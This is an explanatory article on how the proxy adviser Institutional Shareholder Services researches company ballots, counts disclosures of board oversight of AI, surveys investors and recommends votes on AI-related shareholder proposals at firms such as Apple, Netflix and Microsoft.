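# Institutional Shareholder Services and corporate board oversight of AI

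## What ISS is and how its advice reaches a shareholder vote

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) is a US proxy adviser. It researches the items on the ballot at company meetings and recommends how investors should vote on them. Its customers are institutional investors such as pension funds, mutual funds and asset managers, which hold shares in hundreds or thousands of companies and usually vote by proxy, without attending the meeting. ISS and its rival Glass Lewis are the two largest proxy advisers in the United States. Most ballot items concern the election of directors, the auditor and executive pay, but some ballots now carry proposals from shareholders who want a company to disclose or change how it governs artificial intelligence (AI). ISS's sister business, ISS-Corporate, sells governance data and advice to companies. Since 2024 it has published counts of how many large US companies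 tell shareholders that their boards oversee AI.

ISS covered about 51,500 shareholder meetings in about 100 markets in 2024. Its own documents differ on how many clients it served that year. *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research and Analysis* (2024), its statement of compliance with an industry code, gives about 1,600. *Form ADV Part 2A* (2025), the brochure it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a registered investment adviser, gives about 2,000.

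### Origins and owners

Robert Monks, a former federal official who had overseen ERISA, the 1974 law on private pension plans, started ISS in 1985. Nell Minow, the firm's first general counsel and fourth staff member, recalls in *Tribute to Bob Monks* that he originally wanted to persuade institutions to become more active owners, at a time when corporate raiders and entrenched managers were both profiting at shareholders' expense. By her account, most of the fund managers he visited had no interest in activism, but they did want help with their proxies, because ballots had begun to raise questions far more complicated than whether to approve management's directors and auditors. ISS became a proxy adviser to meet that demand. Monks left to start an activist fund in 1989, just as the firm began to break even.

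The firm has changed hands several times since. MSCI, an index and analytics company, acquired it in 2010 as part of RiskMetrics Group, according to Guerdon Associates' *ISS sold* (2017). The private equity firm Vestar Capital Partners bought ISS from MSCI in April 2014 for $364 million. Vestar announced in *Vestar Announces Sale of Institutional Shareholder Services for $720 million* (2017) that it was selling ISS to Genstar Capital, another private equity firm. In November 2020 Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, announced that it would take a majority stake, which it presented as a step in its strategy for environmental, social and governance data. In 2023 it combined ISS with its STOXX index business to form the present parent company, ISS STOXX.

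Deutsche Börse now owns all of ISS STOXX. It agreed on February 11, 2026 to buy the remaining 19.69% from the investment firm General Atlantic, and the deal closed at the end of March for €1.15 billion, according to Deutsche Börse's *Half-yearly financial report 2026* (2026). The ISS documents cited above predate the deal and still list General Atlantic as a part-owner. Because Deutsche Börse is a listed company, its ownership creates a possible conflict of interest, which ISS discloses to clients. When it announced the buyout, Deutsche Börse (2026) said that ISS's research would remain under existing policies against interference by the owner.

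### Research for investors, services for companies

ISS sells investors research reports, voting recommendations and voting services. It uses its ProxyExchange platform to receive clients' ballots, help them vote and keep the records. Fees for its products generally range from $5,000 to more than $1 million.

ISS-Corporate, a wholly owned subsidiary of ISS, sells web-based tools and advice on executive pay, capital structure and governance to the companies whose ballots ISS analyses. According to a directory entry published by SIX, the Swiss exchange operator, it also helps companies prepare for annual meetings and compare their practices with those of their peers. A company can therefore pay one part of ISS for help with a matter on which another part will advise its shareholders. Some of ISS-Corporate's pay tools rely on the same analytical framework that ISS uses to judge equity pay plans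 when they come to a vote.

ISS acknowledges the potential conflict, which critics have long raised, and says a "firewall" separates the two businesses. ISS-Corporate is a separate legal entity with separate premises and day-to-day management. Staff on the two sides may not discuss who ISS-Corporate's clients are, and ISS does not tie its employees' pay to ISS-Corporate's activities or sales. Investors can find out who the clients are, so they can check for a conflict that the analyst who wrote the report is meant to be unaware of. For each meeting, ProxyExchange shows whether ISS has a significant relationship with the company, and any paying relationship with ISS-Corporate counts as significant. Institutional clients can also get the full list of ISS-Corporate's customers. Companies can get the published report on their own meeting without buying anything, and ISS tells them that a purchase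 will not bring preferential treatment. This account relies on ISS's descriptions of its own rules, which do not show how well the firewall works in practice.

ISS's output on AI comes from both sides of this split. ISS-Corporate produces the counts of company disclosures, and it has a commercial interest in companies wanting to improve their governance disclosures. The research arm makes the voting recommendations. If ISS-Corporate reports that few companies describe board oversight of AI, ISS will not necessarily recommend votes against directors at companies that don't.

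### From a proposal to a vote

Suppose a pension fund wants a retailer to report on how its board oversees AI. The fund sends the retailer a resolution with a short supporting argument. If the proposal qualifies under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, the retailer must include it in its proxy statement. The retailer sends this document (SEC form DEF 14A) to shareholders before a meeting to describe its board and the items up for a vote. Rule 14a-8 also lists the grounds on which a company may exclude a proposal.

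Until recently, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal would ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, an informal assurance that enforcement was unlikely. The staff largely stopped reviewing these requests on November 17, 2025. *Proxies in Uncharted Waters* (Mishra, 2026), a summary of an ISS-Corporate memorandum, describes the procedure for the 2025–26 season. The company still had to notify the SEC and the proponent at least 80 calendar days before filing its final proxy statement, and to explain its reasons. But the staff no longer assessed those reasons, except where a company argued that state law made the subject improper for shareholder action. If the company declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, the staff could rely on that declaration alone and reply that they would not object.

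This gave companies more freedom and more exposure. A proponent who objects to an exclusion can go to court, and a company that has only a letter of this kind can no longer point to a regulator's judgment on the merits. Companies had omitted 21% of proposals in 2024 and nearly 30% in 2025, before the change. Among companies that had filed proxy statements by mid-February 2026, more than 71% of proposals were going to a vote, which the memorandum describes as a sign of caution. The sign is weak because these were only the season's early filers, and the remaining proposals, up to 29%, make up about as large a share as the previous year's omissions, although proponents may have withdrawn some of them. The SEC has since moved to rescind Rule 14a-8. In *Lobby Day*, the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) urges Congress to oppose this step.

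If the retailer does not exclude the proposal, it prints the text in the proxy statement with the board's response. Boards usually recommend voting against it and give their reasons.

ISS's analysts then prepare a report from public information. They collect the proxy statement, code each item by type, gather data on the company and apply a voting policy to each item. At least one other person with relevant expertise reviews the result. If the analysts talk to the company or the proponent, the report gives the date, the topic and who initiated the conversation. In 2024 ISS delivered its standard reports on US meetings an average of 21.7 days before the meeting. The retailer would normally receive its copy only after clients did, which leaves about three weeks for it to contest the analysis and for investors to decide how to vote. ISS can issue an updated report or an alert if someone points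 out an error or important new information emerges.

ISS's recommendations depend on which policy the client chooses. The default is the benchmark policy, ISS's standard guidelines, which it revises each year after a survey open to investors, companies and others, and a period of public comment. ISS Governance (2025), the research arm, announced its 2026 changes on November 25, 2025, to apply generally to meetings from February 1. ISS also offers specialty policies, seven of them in 2024, for investors with a particular outlook, such as Catholic institutions, public pension funds and labor union funds. At companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, ISS recommended against the nominee in 3% of director elections in 2024 under the benchmark policy and 33% under the union policy. Two clients may therefore receive opposite advice on the AI proposal.

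Many large investors write their own rules instead. ISS administers more than 400 custom policies and reports that about 90% of the shares it processed in 2024 were linked to them. ISS cites this figure as evidence that clients set their own voting standards. The figure gives that claim some support, but it counts shares rather than investors, so a few very large managers could account for much of it. A custom policy may also match the benchmark on any given question, and ISS helps some clients draft theirs.

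ISS's recommendation does not bind the client, whichever policy it is based on. An investor can override it, and can change a vote already cast until the cut-off before the meeting. Some investors treat ISS's report as one of several inputs, or use it only to identify items that need closer review. ISS has introduced Gov360, a research service without recommendations, and Custom Lens, which lets clients tailor the data, analysis and advice they receive.

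Most shareholder proposals fail. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support rose to 27.9% in the 2026 season, according to data from Broadridge, a firm that processes proxy votes. A result near 30% is therefore ordinary, but at a company with dual-class shares, which give insiders more votes per share than other investors, it can mean that most outside shares voted in favor. For example, a company might have 100 shares, of which insiders own 10 that carry ten votes each and outsiders own 90 that carry one vote each. The insiders then have 100 of the 190 votes. If they all vote against a proposal and 60% of the outside shares vote for it, the company will report support of about 28%. *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that ISS will generally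 recommend votes against directors at companies with unequal voting rights, with some exceptions.

If the AI proposal wins a majority, the board usually has no legal duty to carry it out, because most shareholder proposals are framed as non-binding requests. The board still faces pressure because directors must stand for election. Mishra notes that investors may oppose directors when they disagree with how the board has handled a shareholder proposal, and that this could extend to proposals a company excluded on weak grounds. Investors are most likely to oppose the chair of the governance committee, who already tends to receive the lowest support of any director.

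### What board oversight of a risk means

The retailer's executives manage its risks day to day. Its directors oversee that work by asking for reports, questioning the executives and judging whether the arrangements are adequate. The full board can keep this task or give it to a committee. In *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, a summary of an earlier ISS-Corporate memorandum, Mishra reports that companies have generally assigned AI oversight to an existing committee. Some chose an audit committee that had recently taken on cybersecurity. Others chose a technology committee, or one that handles public policy and social or environmental risk.

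When directors are up for election, the SEC requires the proxy statement to discuss the board's role in overseeing the company's risks. Companies can decide whether the full board or a committee oversees them. No rule requires a separate statement on AI, so companies that discuss AI in this part of the proxy statement do so voluntarily.

Researchers who want to know how many boards oversee AI have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. The narrowest useful measure is explicit board oversight, which means that the company states in its proxy statement that the full board or a named committee oversees AI. A director with a background in AI does not count, because experience is not an assigned responsibility. Nor does an internal AI ethics board, which may consist entirely of employees. Even this measure can overcount, because ISS-Corporate has accepted a mention of AI among the topics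 that a board or committee evaluated during the year, however brief the discussion. It can also miss real oversight, since a board may question executives closely about AI and disclose only that it oversees "technology risk".

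## What ISS's counts of company filings and its surveys show about board oversight of AI

ISS-Corporate has reported that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing board oversight of AI was just over 15% for 2022–23, just over 31% for 2024 and 22% for 2025. The 2025 figure covers only companies that disclosed oversight by the board itself, while in the earlier counts a company could qualify just by having a director with AI experience. Under the narrower definition, disclosure rose from each count to the next.

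### The counts for 2022–23 and 2024

The first count covered proxy statements that S&P 500 companies filed from September 2022 through September 2023. ISS-Corporate searched them for mentions of AI in connection with board oversight and directors' skills. It ignored references to AI in business strategy or in executives' expertise. In *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, Mishra lists three conditions, any one of which was enough for a company to count as having oversight:

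- The full board or a committee oversaw AI, or had evaluated it as one of its topics during the year.
- At least one director had expertise in AI.
- The company had an AI ethics board or a similar body.

Most of the companies that qualified did so because they had a director with AI expertise. These companies made up 13% of the index, while only 1.6% (about eight of roughly 500 companies) disclosed explicit board oversight and 0.8% disclosed an AI ethics board. The three shares add up to 15.4%, barely more than the headline figure, so few companies can have met more than one condition. Most companies with an AI-experienced director therefore had not told shareholders that the board oversaw AI.

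ISS-Corporate also defined expertise broadly. A director qualified through a current or past job, or a board seat, at a company in AI or a "relevant industry". An AI certification or AI-related job title also qualified. Someone who had sat on a technology company's board might therefore count as an AI expert without having worked on AI.

In *AI in Focus in 2025*, Rizak and Lomax applied the same three-part test to 2024 and found that more than 31% of the S&P 500 met it, that 20% had a director with AI expertise and that 2% had an AI ethics board. They give two figures for explicit board oversight: "just under 14%" where they compare it with director expertise, and 11% where they discuss committees. They do not explain the difference, though the higher figure may include boards that only discussed AI during the year. The other percentages do not show which figure is right, because the three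 shares add up to more than 31% with either one, as they would if some companies met several conditions. The true number is probably between about 55 and 70 companies, up from eight.

Audit and risk committees had most of the responsibility for overseeing AI in earlier years, but in 2024 companies most often named the full board. Rizak and Lomax suggest that companies may have come to see risks in AI that go beyond cybersecurity.

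ISS-Corporate has also published two figures for the share of companies that disclosed explicit oversight in 2023. The first count put it at 1.6%, but in *Proxies in Uncharted Waters* Mishra gives 3.2% for 2023 and more than 20% for 2025. The first count ran from September to September, while the later figure may cover the calendar year. That alone would hardly double the result, because most large US companies file their proxy statements in the spring, so both counts would include the same document. ISS-Corporate may also have reclassified some older filings. Its figures for the broad measure differ too. Rizak and Lomax report that this measure grew by more than 84% in a year, which implies about 17% for 2023 instead of the 15% first published. Explicit oversight rose almost fourteenfold by 2025 if it started at 1.6%, and about sevenfold if it started at 3.2%.

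### The figures for 2025

ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* reports that 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025, and 24% disclosed AI policies or frameworks. In the Russell 3000, which also includes much smaller US companies, each figure was 6%. *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability* (Suljanovic, 2026) cites ISS-Corporate figures showing that 69% of S&P 500 companies and 87% of Russell 3000 companies had no director with clearly disclosed AI skills.

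| S&P 500 filings | Broad test | Explicit board oversight | Director with AI expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to September 2023 | just over 15% | 1.6% (later given as 3.2%) | 13% |
| 2024 | just over 31% | 11% or just under 14% | 20% |
| 2025 | no figure | 22% | about 31% |

Under the old test, a company with an AI-skilled director would have passed on that ground alone, so at least 31% of companies would have passed in 2025. The share could have been as high as 53% if none of those companies were among the 22% with board oversight, or slightly higher if companies with ethics boards were also counted. This estimate is rough because ISS-Corporate may have identified AI skills differently in the two years, but it doesn't suggest a decline.

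According to ISS-Corporate's summary, 60% of companies across both indices did not disclose specific AI policies. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the summary. If only 24% of one index and 6% of the other disclosed policies, the share without them should be well above 60%, unless the data had a middle category for partial disclosure.

ISS's research arm published its own figures in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), using January 2026 data from Governance QualityScore, an ISS product that rates companies on their governance. Of the 3,048 companies covered across the Russell 3000 and the S&P 500, 245 (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI, 275 (9%) disclosed AI policies and 481 (16%) had at least one director with AI skills.

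These totals help clarify which companies the 6% covers. It could be the rate for the whole market, since the Russell 3000 normally includes almost every company in the S&P 500, or the rate for only the companies outside the S&P 500. The table below compares ISS's totals with the counts implied by ISS-Corporate's percentages under each reading, assuming 500 companies in the S&P 500 and 2,548 others.

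| Disclosure | Expected if "Russell 3000" leaves out the S&P 500 | Expected if it includes the S&P 500 | ISS's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 263 | 183 | 245 |
| AI policies | 273 | 183 | 275 |
| AI-skilled director | 486 | 396 | 481 |

The totals fit much better if the Russell 3000 figures leave out the S&P 500. The 6% is therefore probably the rate among smaller companies, and the rate for the whole group is about 8%. The S&P 500 would then account for nearly half of the companies that disclose board oversight, although it makes up only a sixth of the sample.

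Information technology companies lead on most measures. In 2024, 51% of those in the S&P 500 met the broad test and 37% had a director with AI expertise. But financial companies led on explicit board oversight in the 2022–23 count, at 4.2%, and utilities led in 2024, at 19%, up from 3% a year earlier. The index has only about 30 utilities, so that increase represents roughly five companies.

For 2025, Suljanovic reports that utilities and information technology led on board oversight, while only about 5% of financial and healthcare companies disclosed it. ISS names Financials and Health Care among the five sectors that supply nearly 75% of all oversight disclosures. Both can be true because ISS is describing how the 245 companies divide among sectors, not how common disclosure is within each sector. Financials and Health Care are large sectors, so they can supply many of the disclosures even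 if most of their companies make none.

### Glass Lewis's count and the effect of company size

Wenger's review for Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival, found a much higher rate among very large companies. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* covers the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a subset of the S&P 500, and reports that 54% disclosed board oversight of AI. Of those, 63% had given the task to a committee, most commonly an audit or technology committee, and 37% had left it with the full board.

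This result is compatible with ISS-Corporate's 22%, because company size can account for most of the gap between the two figures. If the two firms applied the same test, about 110 companies in the S&P 500 disclosed board oversight, including 54 in the S&P 100. The rate would then fall from 54% in the S&P 100 to 14% (56 of 400) in the rest of the S&P 500 and 6% among smaller companies. The 14% is only an estimate, because the firms may have read the filings differently.

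Wenger also found that 45% of the S&P 100 disclosed an AI policy or a clear description of the principles that govern their use of AI. Only 28% disclosed both a policy and board oversight, so Glass Lewis could find no policy at almost half of the companies with board oversight. ISS's data show a similar gap at companies with AI-skilled directors. Within the five leading sectors, these companies were more likely to have AI policies, but across the whole sample at least 206 of the 481 disclosed no policy.

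Counts of individual directors give far lower percentages than counts of companies. According to Suljanovic, 24% of S&P 500 companies had one to three AI-skilled directors and 6% had four or more. If 100 companies had ten directors each, and 24 of the companies had one AI-skilled director and six had four, then 30% of the companies would have an AI-skilled director, but such directors would hold only 48 of the 1,000 seats, or just under 5%. A survey that reports the share of directors with AI expertise can therefore give a figure several times smaller than ISS's without contradicting it.

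### What a count of disclosures cannot show

A yes-or-no count of companies that disclose board oversight of AI groups together very different arrangements. Wenger compares three companies that disclosed some form of oversight in 2025. Meta assigned oversight to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, but its proxy statement did not describe directors' skills or any continuing education for them. Citigroup's Technology Committee reviews management's policies and practices on generative AI, and its directors receive training on AI, although the company identified none of them as an AI expert. Lockheed Martin described a primary role for the full board, divided particular aspects of AI oversight among three committees and named directors with AI expertise.

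Even Lockheed Martin's much fuller account does not show how well its directors oversee AI. A proxy statement does not normally disclose how much time a committee spent on AI, what management told it or whether it ever changed a decision. Those details would be better evidence of the quality of oversight than the committee's name.

ISS's data show that most companies have not publicly described an AI policy or board oversight. Some may have internal rules that they do not publish, so the data do not establish ISS's broader conclusion that most companies are adopting AI in a "policy vacuum" and that deployment is outpacing governance. ISS also did not measure how much AI these companies use. It relies on a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which found that 78% of organisations worldwide reported using AI in 2024. That figure makes a gap between use and governance plausible, but ISS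 cannot tell from it which of the 3,048 companies have one.

Surveys of directors show more of what happens inside boardrooms than filings do, but they rely on directors' own accounts. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) polled about 600 directors of US public companies. They saw AI as the leading challenge to their boards' capabilities, and PwC concludes that boards are still developing the skills, information flows and practices they need to oversee it. Yet only 27% rated specialised expertise, in areas such as cybersecurity, AI or sustainability, as very important when choosing the next director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. Boards may therefore be slow to recruit experts even when they recognise a gap.

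### What investors and companies told ISS in 2025

ISS asked about AI in its 2025 policy survey, which ran from July 24 to August 22 and drew 248 responses (Chen and Cicalese, 2025, *2025 ISS Global Benchmark Policy Survey Summary of Results*). Investors and organisations affiliated with them, mostly asset managers, submitted 165 of the responses. The other 83 came from non-investors, including 57 public companies, 16 advisers to companies and four individual directors.

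The survey result that ISS-Corporate has publicised most is about risk frameworks. ISS asked whether it was appropriate to expect companies with significant AI use to assess the technology's risks with a global framework, such as the OECD's AI principles or the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Among investors, 58% thought this was probably timely for most companies, while 84% of non-investors thought it was probably premature.

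In a passage that Suljanovic quotes, ISS-Corporate later described the 84% as the share of non-investors who thought it premature for companies to disclose AI frameworks, but the survey question was about using a framework. ISS-Corporate, which has a commercial interest in the matter, then presented the difference between investors and non-investors as a sign that 2026 would be a "tipping point" for disclosure.

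ISS also asked whether companies should say publicly how their boards oversee AI, and on this question investors and non-investors were closer. Among investors, 43% said companies should do so in all or most cases, and 54% said only where AI plays a significant role in the business. Among non-investors, the figures were 13% and 73%. Large majorities of both groups therefore accepted that at least some companies should disclose. They disagreed mainly about whether to expect disclosure from companies that make little use of AI.

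In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, Wenger reports, 65% of US investors said that all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI, a higher share than ISS found. ISS surveyed different respondents in a different year, and it worded its question differently. It offered a middle option, limited to companies with significant AI use, which most of its respondents chose.

In ISS's survey, only 19% of investors and 18% of non-investors called disclosure a strong indicator that a board understands AI. Most investors (69%) said that disclosure alone does not necessarily imply a solid understanding, and another 12% saw little correlation between the two. Investors who want companies to report board oversight may therefore see such reports as a starting point for further questions.

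ISS also asked what information would help show that a board is equipped to oversee AI, and let respondents choose several answers. Chen and Cicalese give the results as shares of all the answers chosen, which makes the options look about equally popular. When the results are recalculated as shares of respondents, about 88% of investors considered disclosure of directors' AI expertise relevant, compared with 50% of non-investors. Non-investors most often chose evidence that a company had built AI into its risk management (69%), which 84% of investors also chose.

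Although investors were interested in expertise, only 21% said that most boards should have some AI expertise among their members. Another 40% would limit the need for an expert or a dedicated committee to companies where AI is central or poses significant risks, and 38% thought that other boards could rely on outside advisers. Among non-investors, 58% chose outside advisers. These answers seem to conflict with Rizak and Lomax's view that directors' experience is the primary indication of a board's readiness for AI.

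### Who chooses to answer

ISS did not draw a random sample, so the survey does not measure the opinions of investors or companies in general. Respondents are likely to care about corporate governance or ISS's policies. They also know that ISS may use their answers to change its voting advice, so companies that fear a new requirement and investors who want one have a reason to answer strategically when they say whether it is premature or timely.

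The non-investor results come from particularly few responses. The 84% represents 48 of the 57 non-investors who answered that question, a group that includes both companies and their advisers. About 46% of all non-investor respondents named the US as their main market. The result therefore does not show that 84% of US companies hold this view.

The investor group is larger, but each response counts equally, however much money the respondent manages. About 35% of investors reported more than $100 billion in assets, while a few had less than $100 million. The 58% therefore does not indicate how many shares would support a proposal on AI. ISS's *2025 Annual Global Policy Benchmark Survey* (2025) required respondents to identify themselves and asked them to give their organisation's "house" view as far as possible. This makes the answers more useful than anonymous personal opinions, although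 an organisation may still vote differently from its house view at a particular company.

### The 2026 survey

ISS appears to have dropped the subject from its next survey, which opened on July 21, 2026 and closed on August 14. Cleary Gottlieb's *Insights from the 2026 ISS STOXX Governance Annual Global Survey* (2026) lists the survey's headings as board elections, shareholder rights, compensation, audit and auditors, and environmental and social topics. Goltser and Descovich's *ISS Annual Policy Survey Signals 2027 Changes* (2026), Ervine's *ISS Launches Annual Global Benchmark Policy Survey* (2026) and Fenwick's *ISS Opens Its 2026 Benchmark Policy Survey* (2026) summarize the questions and mention none about AI. They describe questions on subjects including directors' tenure, unequal voting rights, executive pay, semiannual financial reporting and climate disclosure.

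The summaries focus on topics relevant to US companies, so the survey may have included a question on AI that they left out. But ISS put its 2025 questions on AI to respondents in all countries, and similar questions in 2026 would have been relevant to US companies too. If ISS asked none, the 2026 results cannot show whether the gap between investors and companies has narrowed, and the 2025 answers remain its latest survey evidence on AI oversight.

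## What ISS has recommended on shareholder proposals about AI

The *Concise Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) for ISS's main US policy, which apply to meetings from February 1, 2026, contain specific rules for several kinds of social and environmental proposal, such as requests for climate reports, but none for AI proposals. ISS counts AI proposals as social and environmental ones, so it applies its general test for that category unless a narrower rule fits. The concise guidelines are drawn from a longer document, which may include more on particular kinds of AI request.

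### The general test

Under the general test ISS decides case by case, mainly by asking whether a proposal is likely to enhance or protect shareholder value. Its analysts consider eight factors:

- whether laws or regulations already deal with the issue adequately
- whether the company has already responded sufficiently
- whether the request is too prescriptive, or too burdensome in its scope or deadline
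- how the company's practices compare with any industry standards
- whether the company has faced significant controversies, fines, penalties or litigation over the issue
- if the proposal seeks disclosure, whether shareholders can already find enough information
- if the proposal seeks disclosure, whether it would reveal confidential information and put the company at a competitive disadvantage
- whether the proposal concerns substantive matters that may affect shareholders' interests, including their rights

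ISS assigns no weights to these factors, so its analysts have considerable discretion. They would have reason to support a request for an AI report at a company that discloses little and has recently been in court over its use of AI, but they could reject the same request at a company that already publishes a detailed account of its AI policies. A proposal on how the board should organise itself is less likely to win their support, because they may find it too prescriptive.

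ISS may apply a narrower rule to some proposals about AI because of their subject. Its rule on requests that a company assess the human rights risks in its operations could cover a proposal on facial recognition. Its climate rules could cover a request for data on the emissions of AI data centers.

### What changed in 2026

ISS used to support several common kinds of social and environmental proposal by default. For 2026 it moved four of them to a case-by-case approach, as ISS's *Americas Policy Updates* set out:

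- reports on climate risk and greenhouse gas emissions
- disclosure of diversity policies and workforce data
- reports on human rights and labor standards
- disclosure of political contributions and trade association spending

Under its old rule, for example, ISS generally supported requests for greenhouse gas reports unless an exception applied, such as when the company already disclosed enough. It now considers much the same questions but no longer favors the request by default.

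ISS attributed all four changes to client feedback. For the climate, diversity and human rights proposals, it also cited falling shareholder support, and for climate and diversity, changing regulation and better company disclosure. Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) points to another possible reason, complaints from industry groups and political actors that proxy advisers favored such proposals without considering the company's circumstances or shareholder returns. The two explanations overlap, since clients feel political pressure too. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, an ISS review of voting in the first half of the year, lists fear of a politically motivated backlash among the likely reasons some investors have stopped supporting proposals they used to back.

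The change probably made little difference to most AI proposals, because AI was not one of the four topics and ISS already judged requests for human rights risk assessments case by case. The proposals most likely to have lost default support are those asking companies that are building AI data centers for emissions reports. ISS also added the eighth factor, on shareholders' interests and rights, to the general test that year.

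*ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order* (Duman, 2026) reports that ISS has since revised its benchmark policy again, effective February 1, 2027. Any change to how ISS treats AI would therefore first affect votes in the 2027 season.

### The specialty policies

ISS's Sustainability policy, which clients can choose, includes a rule on AI that the concise benchmark guidelines lack. ISS's *Sustainability Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* (2025) introduced the rule for meetings from February 2026. Under it, ISS will generally support shareholder proposals on AI that ask a company to prepare reports or adopt policies in line with internationally accepted frameworks. The risks it lists include energy and water use, child safety, privacy, bias, surveillance, misinformation, job losses and weapons. The rule covers the whole life of an AI system, from components and training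 data to customers' uses of it.

ISS described the rule as putting its existing practice for these clients in writing, and said that clients at recent roundtables had made AI a priority. The rule does not name the frameworks, but *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Hong, 2025), an ISS research report, discusses several likely candidates, including the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. ISS's *Climate Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* (2025) also include a new section on AI.

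The default under the Sustainability policy is therefore to support an AI report that follows a recognised framework, while the benchmark policy has no default. News reports that "ISS backed" an AI proposal normally refer to the benchmark recommendation.

### When AI could lead to votes against directors

ISS may also recommend votes against individual directors, a committee or the whole board for "material failures" of risk oversight, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Its examples are bribery, large or repeated regulatory fines, demonstrably poor oversight of environmental and social risks, significant adverse legal judgments or settlements, and hedging of company stock. The list is not exhaustive and does not mention AI, but it is broad enough to cover a company that paid a very large fine because of an AI system its board had failed to supervise.

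The rule requires a failure, so a company's silence about AI in its proxy statement is not enough to trigger it. On climate, ISS generally opposes the chair of the responsible committee at large emitters of greenhouse gases unless the company discloses its climate risks in detail, including how the board governs them, and sets appropriate targets for cutting emissions. The guidelines set no comparable minimum for AI, even though many investors in ISS's 2025 survey wanted most companies to disclose board oversight of AI.

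Glass Lewis added a provision on board oversight of AI to its US guidelines for 2025. It expects companies that use or develop AI to consider adopting strong internal frameworks that include ethical considerations and effective oversight. It generally does not base voting recommendations on a company's AI oversight or disclosure unless a material incident has occurred. If poor oversight or management of AI has materially harmed shareholders, Glass Lewis identifies the directors or committee responsible for AI and examines how the board responded. It may recommend votes against the responsible directors if it finds the oversight, response or disclosure insufficient.

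In practice, ISS and Glass Lewis hold similar positions. Both would need evidence of a serious failure before opposing a director over AI. Glass Lewis gives boards more notice of how it would proceed, and if a company has named a committee to oversee AI, Glass Lewis knows whom to hold responsible.

ISS may also recommend votes against directors, case by case, if the board failed to act on a shareholder proposal that won a majority of the votes cast the previous year. No AI proposal won a majority in 2023 or the first half of 2024, and no social or environmental proposal did in the first half of 2026.

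### The AFL-CIO proposals of 2024

The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labor unions, filed the best-supported AI proposals of 2024. It asked five technology, media and entertainment companies (Apple, Comcast, Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros.) to report on how they used AI and disclose any ethical guidelines they had adopted for it. In FTI Consulting's review *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, Cavé, Hearon and O’Brien note that union funds were particularly concerned about AI's effects on workers. Shareholders first made requests of this type in 2024, and some also asked the company to clarify the board's role in overseeing AI.

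Apple and Disney asked the SEC to let them keep the proposal off their ballots. Rule 14a-8 allows a company to exclude a proposal about its ordinary business operations, on the theory that shareholders should not vote on day-to-day management. Both companies argued that their use of AI was ordinary business, and Apple added that the proposal would micromanage it. The SEC rejected both requests, concluding that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" and did not micromanage Apple. Under the procedure for the 2025–26 season, the SEC's staff would not normally have ruled on this argument.

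The AFL-CIO withdrew the proposal at Comcast and Disney after the companies promised better disclosure. The other three proposals went to a vote and received 37.5% of the votes cast at Apple, 43.3% at Netflix and more than 20% at Warner Bros. Glass Lewis supported all three.

ISS's advice is harder to establish because ISS writes its meeting reports for clients, and outsiders usually learn what it recommended only if a client, the company or the proponent reveals it. Cavé and colleagues found ISS's recommendations on only seven AI proposals from January 2023 to June 2024. ISS opposed the one at Microsoft and supported the other six, which they do not name. They had previously analysed how proxy advisers approached the proposals at Apple and Microsoft. If that analysis included ISS's advice on Apple, ISS must have supported the proposal there, because it opposed only Microsoft's. The same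 reasoning does not apply to Netflix, whose meeting took place after that analysis.

The review does not quote ISS's reasons at Apple either, but it says the advisers generally considered the risks, regulation, past controversies, and the disclosures of the company and its peers. These considerations closely match ISS's general test, as do the boards' arguments against the proposals. Boards objected that a report could reveal strategic information, and pointed to their existing policies, processes and disclosures. A company that wanted ISS's support would have had to persuade its analysts on one of those points.

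### Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

In a 2023 shareholder proposal, Arjuna Capital, a socially responsible investment firm, asked Microsoft to report on the risks that AI-generated misinformation and disinformation posed to the company's operations and finances and to the public. ISS and Glass Lewis both recommended voting against the proposal because they considered Microsoft's existing disclosure sufficient. Glass Lewis also took into account the measures Microsoft had introduced to reduce the risks.

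Arjuna filed similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta. Glass Lewis opposed only three of the 20 AI proposals that went to a vote in the period. Cavé and colleagues identify two of them, the one at Microsoft and one for a new board committee at Amazon, so Glass Lewis opposed at most one of Arjuna's other proposals. It seems to have objected to the Microsoft proposal because of what the company already disclosed, not because it thought misinformation was unsuitable for a report.

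In the Amazon proposal, the AFL-CIO asked for a committee dedicated to the human rights risks of AI. Trillium Asset Management asked Alphabet for reports on its algorithms in 2022 and 2023, and in 2024 asked it to amend the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee to make clear that the committee was responsible for AI. The Amazon proposal and Trillium's 2024 proposal were among those with the least support. Cavé and colleagues attribute this to investors' reluctance to tell a board how to divide its work, which is also a consideration in ISS's test.

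The table lists these proposals alongside those on AI use. A dash means the FTI review does not give the recommendation or the result.

| Company and year | Request | Glass Lewis | ISS | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | For | – | 43.3% |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | For | Probably for | 37.5% |
| Warner Bros., 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | For | – | More than 20% |
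| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on misinformation risks | Against | Against | – |
| Alphabet and Meta, 2024 | Reports on specific AI risks | – | – | 10–20% |
| Amazon, 2024 | Reports on specific AI risks | – | – | 10–20% |
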